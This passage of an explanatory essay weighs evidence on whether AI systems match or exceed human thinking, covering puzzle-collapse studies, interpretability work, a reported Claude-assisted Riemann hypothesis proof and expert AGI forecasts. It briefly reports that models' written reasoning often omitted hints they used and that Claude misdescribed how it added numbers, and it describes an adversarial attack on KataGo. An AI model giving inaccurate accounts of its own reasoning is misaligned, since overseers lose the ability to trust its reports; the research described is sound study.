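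Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, but the collapse still came at about the same point. Critics suspected that the models had already learned this famous algorithm, so the researchers repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, and got the same result. They concluded that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. That conclusion is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, but the Checker Jumping algorithm involves trying every possible move and backing up from dead ends, so following it still requires searching for the solution.

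### Objections and repeats

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credited the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. His best point is that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had set such puzzles and marked the models down for not solving them. They later limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and noted that most of their models already failed at three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

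Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, only on solvable versions, ten times each. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle is easy because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time. Nobody is separated from their own agent, and the solution repeats the same kind of crossing 197 times. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle needs.

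Lawsen's other objection was that the models ran out of space, or stopped early to save it. He estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full solution for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not 13. But the collapse came at eight or nine disks, which need only 2,550 to 5,110 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues add that with ten disks the first illegal move usually came within the first 100 or so moves, and a lack of space does not explain an error that early.

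Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, but he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks, so a model could write one from memory.

Another explanation is that small mistakes accumulate. If a model gets each move right with probability *q*, it gets *M* moves right with probability *q*<sup>*M*</sup>. At 99% accuracy per move, its chance of solving the puzzle is 73% with five disks, 8% with eight and almost zero with ten, which looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning. But if the rate of mistakes were constant, the first one would come after about the same number of moves however many disks there were. Claude sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed within 50 with twelve. Accumulated mistakes therefore explain much of the failure,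 but something about the larger puzzle also makes mistakes more likely.

If slips are the main problem, dividing the work into small, checked steps should help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, without checking each step by a vote, and it still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of Gemini in conversation did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues gave a small OpenAI model the rule for choosing each move, asked it for one move at a time, and repeated each request until one answer led by three votes. The model solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making 1,048,575 moves without an error.

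Voting makes errors much rarer. Suppose a single answer is right with probability *q* = 0.998, so it is wrong once in 500 times. Even if all the wrong answers agree, the wrong one wins the vote with probability (1 − *q*)³ / (*q*³ + (1 − *q*)³), or about eight times in a billion. The chance of finishing a million moves is then about 99%, compared with practically zero without the vote. *LEAD* (2026) likewise found on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping that models need to break long tasks into parts to stay reliable. These results show that much of the weakness lies in carrying out a long procedure, but they don't show that a model could have worked out the procedure for itself.

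### A related failure in 2026 models

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested newer models on a puzzle whose solutions are too random to have been in their training data. A hidden formula combines several terms, and the model has to find the next term from examples. Each term has a switch, and equals 1 only if the switch and a few particular input bits are all 1. The formula outputs 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise.

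Suppose the inputs are four bits, each term uses two of them, and the model has already learned that the first term uses bits 1 and 2. In one example, the first term is switched on, the input is 1101 and the output is 0. The first term contributes 1, so the new term must also be 1 to make the output 0, which means it uses two of bits 1, 2 and 4. In the next example, the first term is off, the input is 0111 and the output is 1. The new term is again 1, so it uses two of bits 2, 3 and 4, and only bits 2 and 4 fit both examples.

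With 30 known terms the reasoning is the same, but the model has to cancel all the active ones correctly before it can identify the new one. Koplow and colleagues supply the correct earlier terms each time, so mistakes about them cannot carry over. The number of examples needed does not grow with depth.

On deep versions of this puzzle, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 solved at most 3 in 100 without tools. When they could write and run code, their accuracy mostly recovered. Models therefore still had some difficulty with long, exact procedures in 2026, although this puzzle differs from Apple's and neither model is its maker's latest.

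People disagree about what the recovery means. Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools, and compared a model that uses them to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a mathematics exam. A teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands, but an employer usually wants the answer itself. If overtaking is judged by results, the score with code is the relevant one, provided that people can use computers too.

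### Models that define a concept and misapply it

The puzzles test long procedures, but a model can also fail in a single step. In *Potemkin Understanding* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues report that GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When they asked whether the word rhymed, it answered no.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they had to classify examples of it, write new ones or edit existing ones. On a scale where 0 means no errors and 1 means no better than chance, their error rates averaged 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

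Mancoridis and colleagues explain why an exam that tests people's understanding of a concept may not test a model's. A set of questions is a good exam for people if none of the wrong ways in which people apply the concept would produce correct answers to all of them. A model may misunderstand the concept in a way that people don't. It can then answer every question correctly and still apply the concept wrongly elsewhere.

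The contrast with people is partly an assumption. Many people can define the sunk-cost fallacy and still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket, and some can define a sonnet but not write one. A stronger test would give people the same definitions and tasks. In another test, models judged examples they had written themselves, and reasoning models such as o3-mini contradicted themselves much less than GPT-4o did. The experiment doesn't show how often the models of late 2026 make such mistakes.

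### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Keyon Vafa, a co-author of that article, led another 2025 experiment on whether accurate predictions show that a network has found the law behind what it predicts. Kepler described the planets' paths accurately before Newton explained them with a force, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on about ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces and searched for a formula that matched its answers.

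The formula looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The researchers also gave three language models, including o3, some of the forces in a solar system and asked for the rest. The models' answers did not follow Newton's law either, although their training data certainly included descriptions of it.

The experiment supports part of LeCun's complaint that language models lack a world model. Guerzhoy treats that complaint as a claim about what the models can learn. But the transformer could predict the next position from the shape of a long stretch of orbit, so it did not need to learn about forces. In 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues gave a transformer continuous positions instead of tokens, added noise during training and limited its input to the most recent positions. This transformer did develop internal representations of the force.

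The last change works because of how motion depends on force. If *x*ₜ is a planet's position at step *t*, Δ*t* is the time between steps and *a* is its acceleration, then approximately

*x*ₜ₊₁ = 2*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁ + *a*(Δ*t*)².

A network that sees only *x*ₜ and *x*ₜ₋₁ can't fit a long curve, so it has to work out the acceleration *a*, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Vafa's network therefore failed to learn the law because of its training conditions, not because transformers in general can't learn it. But Liu's team knew which conditions would help because they already knew what they wanted the network to find.

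### Passing for a person

Bergen's best-known experiment tested how well machines imitate people. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Bergen reported 1,023 such games. In each one, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which one they thought was human.

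| Machine | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play the same character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, with minimal instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, with minimal instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, with minimal instructions | 21% |

The character was a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When GPT-4.5 played this role, judges picked it as the human far more often than they picked the real people, but it lost most of its games without the role. Its success therefore depended on both human advice about how to seem human and its ability to follow that advice.

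In *A test of artificial intelligence*, Mitchell dismisses Turing's criterion because "really dumb chatbots" met it decades ago. That dismissal is too quick for this version of the game, which ELIZA clearly lost. But ELIZA mostly turns people's statements back into questions, and it still beat a real person nearly a quarter of the time, so five minutes with an untrained judge is a lenient test. The test also gives no evidence about how a program produces its answers, because the judges see only words.

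### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can examine a network's internal activity, which Pfungst could not do with the horse. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute, made of "features" that each respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They mapped how the features affected one another, then turned some up or down in the real model to see whether its answer changed as expected.

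Measurements showed that the model used two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other worked out that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, as people do when they explain addition.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a task with no plus sign. The model was completing a reference to volume 36 of a journal, and adding 36 to 1959 gives that volume's year, 1995. This is evidence that the model reuses the same piece of arithmetic in different settings rather than simply storing an answer to each sum. Other features were shared between English, French and Chinese.

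In October 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied how the same model decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens of different lengths, so it has to keep track of the number of characters. They found that the model represents the running count as a position on a curve and compares it with the line's width to determine how much space is left. They could also make the model miscount by inserting certain characters.

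Finding shared parts in a model doesn't show how much of its success depends on them, or whether they keep working on harder problems. Lindsey's team got a satisfying account of how the model reached its answer for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples also come from a small model that is now old.

Like the account of the addition, the written working of reasoning models may also be false. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and looked at the cases where a model had evidently used one. The written working mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Apple's analysis of the working is therefore better evidence of what the models wrote than of how they reached their answers.

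### Methods from research on animals

Psychologists who study animals have dealt with similar problems for over a century. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue that AI researchers should borrow these psychologists' methods, because a test designed for people can make another kind of mind look more or less able than it is.

One example of a test that was too harsh measured whether dogs could keep track of hidden objects. Experimenters hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, which suggested that they lacked this ability. Later work showed that the moving container distracted them, and dogs did better on other tests of the same ability.

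Something similar happens when language models do arithmetic. A model may receive 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, and 89012 as 890 and 12, so the digits it has to add don't line up. Voudouris and colleagues report that models do much better when researchers reduce this misalignment. Apple also tested models harshly, and more crudely, by including river-crossing puzzles that had no solution.

Clever Hans is an example of the opposite error, which Pfungst addressed by removing one possible cue at a time. AI researchers can do the same by rewording a question, changing irrelevant details or removing the instructions that a model like Centaur should need. If the score does not fall, the cue was not responsible for it.

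Researchers' expectations can also distort the results. The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats* reports that Adrian de Wynter examined 315 AI papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that 57% assumed human-like traits in their premises. Among 47 papers that set out to study such traits, 77% concluded that they were present. He also built a tiny neural network out of goats in a computer game, to show that a calculation seems much less like a mind when it isn't presented through a chat window. This demonstration is a good reason to distrust first impressions, but it does not show that a model lacks any particular ability, because a calculation gives the same answers whatever carries it out.

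Comparing errors is often more informative than comparing scores. Suppose a person and a model each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, we expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 82% of the questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they match on 96%, they exceed chance by 14 points out of a possible 18, a ratio of 0.78, and they probably find the same things hard. Robert Geirhos and colleagues used this ratio to study image recognition in 2020. People's errors resembled each other's, but the networks' errors matched people's little more than chance would predict. Later networks, trained on far more images, made errors more like people's.

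### What a different mechanism can tell us

Once researchers know how a system gets its answers, they can predict where it will fail. Pfungst could predict that Hans would fail behind a screen, and Koplow's results suggest letting a model use code for long exact calculations. But a system that uses an unfamiliar method and fails in different ways from people may still do better than they do at most of the work they would give it.

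Years after Go programs overtook the best players, an amateur could still exploit their weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Its games revealed that KataGo often misjudged large circular groups of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this and won 14 of 15 games against a leading program without a computer's help during play. KataGo's developers then trained it on such positions, but later attacks still beat it.

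A good human player would have anticipated the circle, so KataGo evidently did not learn the game the way people do. It still beats professionals who play normally. The weakness matters most in jobs where an opponent has the time and a reason to look for it.

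## What AI systems have done outside tests

Whoever writes a test chooses the problem and decides what counts as a correct answer. In real work somebody still has to do both, and usually guide and check the work too. We need to know which of these jobs people did for a machine to judge what it has achieved.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their field. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859 while studying how common prime numbers are. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* above 1 is

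*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + … = ∏ 1/(1 − *p*<sup>−*s*</sup>),

where the product runs over all the primes *p*. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other points have real part 1/2.

The positions of these zeros limit how much the number of primes can differ from its predicted value. A formula that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss predicts about 78,627 primes below a million, and there are 78,498. If no zero has a real part above *θ*, the error in this prediction for primes below *x* grows no faster than roughly *x*<sup>*θ*</sup>. For *x* = 10²⁰, this limit is about 10¹⁰ if *θ* is 1/2, but 10¹⁸ if *θ* is 0.9. There are only about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰, so the second limit is too loose to be of much use.

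Claude had already attempted the problem that summer. It failed to prove the hypothesis but produced a new result on a related question, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product. An August 2026 paper lists Claude as its author and credits Jarred Sumner, a programmer, with posing the problem and guiding the work. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician, Ralph Furman, studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. Alpöge had his proof three months later.

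### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website, with about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step of a proof. He had worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He published no proof that people could read. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he said a full written version would be unreadable because the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later apologized for a joke about that figure, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so it is safer to rely on the size of the code.

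Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement about simpler number systems. Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there are at most ten solutions. One takes derivatives to check for repeats. For example, (*x* − 3)² is zero at 3, and so is its derivative, 2(*x* − 3). But whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method does not apply to them directly.

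Alpöge says that he found a substitute for the derivatives, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that Claude suggested a length of √*X*, where *X* is a quantity in the argument. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

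By this account, a human expert chose the problem and the general approach, and the machine took some of the decisive steps. Outsiders have little other evidence. Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, which draws on the Washington Post, notes that it was unclear how much each had contributed or how much computing power they had used. Alpöge also works for Claude's maker, which went public the same week. He called the timing "horrible" and denied the cynical explanation. His employer's interest is a reason for caution about how the proof came about, but not about whether it is correct, because anyone can check the code.

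### Checking a proof that nobody can read

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and what earlier steps have established. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that the kernel is conventional, literal software that works quite differently from Claude, so this is not one AI model checking another's work.

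A kernel can still approve a worthless proof if the code proves the wrong theorem or adds a convenient assumption, or if the kernel itself has a bug. On 21 November, after checks for each of these problems, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified both the statement and the proof. Mathlib is the main shared library of mathematics in Lean.

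| What could go wrong | How the communities checked |
|---|---|
| The code states the hypothesis incorrectly | It uses the version already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined |
| The files do not compile | Dozens of people compiled them and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves some other theorem | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's version |
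| A bug lets a false step through | Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the exported proof, and two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one |

Other mathematicians checked the work. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes a public record of checks kept by Andrew Sutherland of MIT. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the five central theorems depended on only three standard axioms. Someone also rebuilt the project on a computer with no network connection and got the same 61.5 billion bytes of proof. Techno-Science reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and found no errors.

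The Riemann hypothesis is almost certainly proved. The communities' certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of a more general version for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided whether to pay it. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay does not imply that the institute doubts the proof.

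### Correct, but not yet understood

The mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, told the BBC the same and found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI. Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis and wanted a proof mainly to learn why it is true and to get ideas for other problems. They have not yet got either from Alpöge's code.

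Specialists may understand the proof fairly soon. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that an unnamed team has compressed the proof's code to about 76,000 lines. If he is right, more than 99.5% of the code was unnecessary, and specialists could study what remains.

Some critics objected to the way Alpöge released his work. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called the note messy and thought Alpöge should have explained the proof better before publishing it, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*. Brian Conrad of Stanford told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one doesn't fully understand, as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

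Conrad had another candidate in mind, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome whose doctorate he had supervised. Masullo released an unfinished proof of his own on the same day. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, and it takes a completely different approach. Conrad considers it credible and free of major gaps. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that the draft is 900 pages long and that Masullo had shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it.

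If Masullo's proof holds up, the hypothesis was within human reach, and the machine's advantage was speed. The comparison of 12 years with six weeks is rough, though, because Alpöge had already worked on related topics and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many copies of Claude ran at once.

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. His comparison fits the evidence better, because one collaboration cannot show what Claude would have done without Alpöge's choice of approach. But Alpöge says he could not keep up with Claude in the final stage, even though the problem was in his own field.

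### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from one unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. That many results would be harder to attribute to lucky matches between problem and method than a single success. Understanding AI puts the number of significant results at 706, but the number of correct ones may be lower because OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems the model attempted.

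One of the manuscripts proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that the real parts of the zeros are all below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the proof. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says the proof uses many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that, at first glance, he thinks the proof by Alpöge and Claude is completely different.

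Keating's remarks are relevant to Deutsch's complaint that nobody knows how to make a machine create new explanations. Combining known ideas in a way that specialists had missed for decades is already much of what good mathematicians do. If the later proof contains a new idea, it will matter whether the idea came from Claude or from Alpöge.

It can be hard to tell how much of a result to credit to AI. In September OpenAI announced a solution to another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper names OpenAI as the author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. According to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, which relays the BBC's report, some critics claimed that OpenAI had relied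 on earlier researchers' work more than it disclosed, and mathematicians have less confidence in this proof than in the one for the Riemann hypothesis. The work reportedly cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems in parallel, according to ENTER.CO.

### Software, and research without a proof checker

As in mathematics, a computer can check much of the work in programming. In July 2026 AI agents ported the codebase of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner, who posed the zeta problem to Claude, created Bun, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Porting a program means rewriting it in another language or for another kind of system, so the old version shows what the new one should do, and engineers can run the same tests on both. A port is long and laborious but unusually well specified, whereas an agent that builds a new product has no old version to compare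 it with.

Open-ended research is harder to check. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. This is a small sample, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly, though they also know best what a good answer would need. No program like Lean's kernel could have checked whether the agents' results were good enough as they worked.

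Studies of programmers show a similar gap between the amount of work and its value. In September 2026 MIT Sloan reported findings by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This may be partly because writing code is only one stage of making software. If coding originally took 36% of the time, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise total output by 30%. This is only an illustration, because it treats the rise in coding activity as a rise in speed. It also doesn't explain the lack of a matching rise in downloads, which suggests that many of the extra releases were ones few people wanted.

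Programmers can also be wrong about how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools from early 2025. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error was wide enough that AI may have had no effect. The estimate of time saved is probably too low, because some developers had by then become unwilling to do tasks without AI.

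### Robots at work

Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most repeat set movements in places engineers have arranged for them. They overtook people at welding and lifting long ago, as calculators did at arithmetic, so they are poor evidence about cognition.

Humanoid robots that use neural networks have also begun to do factory work, but the jobs are still simple. In November 2025 the company Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over 11 months. They ran for about 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour. The robots did one task at one kind of workstation, and the data come from the manufacturer.

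Homes are harder because every kitchen is different and people keep moving things. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried it, a person remotely controlled everything she saw it do, and it took five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher. The language models that controlled simulated robots in November 2026 also did badly at loading dishwashers. A remotely operated robot shows that the hardware can do the job while a person still provides the cognition.

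### AI systems that work on AI

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on machines becoming better than people at designing machines. AI companies now publish figures on how much of this work their own systems do, but outsiders cannot easily check the figures.

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The study of software releases suggests that the share of code is a poor guide to the share of useful work. In September Anthropic reported, using a broader measure, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure.

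OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. But Help Net Security reported that, by OpenAI's own measurements, people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

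These percentages do not translate directly into faster progress. If AI did 26% of the research instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to eliminate 90% of the time it now takes, counting the wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet self-sustaining. A loop can speed up progress without sustaining itself, as in Chalmers's example, where each gain is half the last and progress levels off. If each gain brought another at least as large, progress would continue without new contributions from people. Figures on how much code or research AI produces measure the systems' output, not how much each improvement contributes to the next, so they do not show how close the companies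 are to a self-sustaining loop.

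## Forecasts by experts and how earlier ones turned out

AI companies' figures about their own research don't show when machines will outperform humans in all areas, so people who want a date usually ask experts. The longest-running survey of AI researchers began in 2016. Its fourth edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026.

Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence". Katja Grace and colleagues defined this in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first edition, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a stricter standard than the usual definitions of AGI, because it covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. The table gives the year in which the researchers' combined forecast reaches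 a 50% chance, for this milestone and for the automation of all occupations.

| Year of survey | Researchers | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the newest edition, the researchers answered in December 2024. Their date of 2042 therefore doesn't reflect what AI systems did in 2025 and 2026.

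The forecast date for all tasks moved most between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, but it has not always moved closer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when another team surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019, their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

### How the wording changes the date

In the newest edition, the date for all occupations is 56 years later than the date for all tasks. It should be no later, because an occupation is a set of tasks, and machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

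AI Impacts puts the two questions to different people, chosen at random, so no individual has to have contradicted themselves, but the two groups should have similar views. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers do not know why the gap is so large. One likely cause is that people asked about all occupations must first estimate dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and for a job they expect to be among the last that machines take over. They then have a hard case in mind when they consider all occupations, while people asked about "every task" may be picturing a typical one. A journalist could truthfully report either 2042 or 2098 from this one survey as the date by which researchers expect machines to outdo people.

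AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. It asks some people for the years by which the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks others to estimate the chance for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and they tend to give later forecasts.

Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that combining the answers requires further choices. The analyst has to fit a curve to the three points each person supplies, then merge the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050 at 95%, 40% and 30%. A combined forecast based on the average, 55%, reaches 50% before 2050, while one based on the median, 40%, reaches it after 2050.

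### A forecast with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the project. In June 2026 the institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on answers from April and May. It defines AGI as AI that does better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

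The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

It would be easy to report this as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the condition lowers it:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, given before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which happens some time after 2050.

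Even the 40% is approximate, because it is the product of two medians that may come from different people. For example, one member of a three-person panel might give AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The second might give 80% and 20%, and the third 99% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 16% and 89%, with a median of 25%.

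An earlier question caused more confusion. The institute had asked the same panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. According to *Introducing LEAP*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. The expected share and the probability can be very different. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and who therefore thinks a majority for it is impossible, answers 23%. So does an expert who sees a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will.

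### Whether current methods are enough

For its 2025 panel on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran a survey that asked about methods rather than dates. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought AGI was unlikely or very unlikely to come from scaling up current approaches, which means training similar systems with more data and computation.

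Someone who thinks current methods will fail may still expect better ones soon, although people often quote the 76% as evidence that AGI is a long way off. A small poll suggests that some researchers do expect a breakthrough soon. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results in Romanian. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. But 52% said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. If nobody who thinks AGI exists also said that it needs a breakthrough, then at least 18% of the researchers expect both the breakthrough and AGI within five years.

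The AAAI's question is also dated. When its panel reported in March 2025, reasoning models were only a few months old, and some respondents may not have counted them as a current approach.

### Individual forecasts and the interests behind them

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the Wall Street Journal Magazine in October 2026 that AGI could arrive in 2028 or 2029. He had told Axios in December 2025 that it might be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. His range moved from 2030–2035 to 2028–2029 in ten months. Part of his reason is the progress of AI agents, though he still sees gaps in systems' reasoning, learning and memory. His employer sells the technology, and he has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take it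 seriously.

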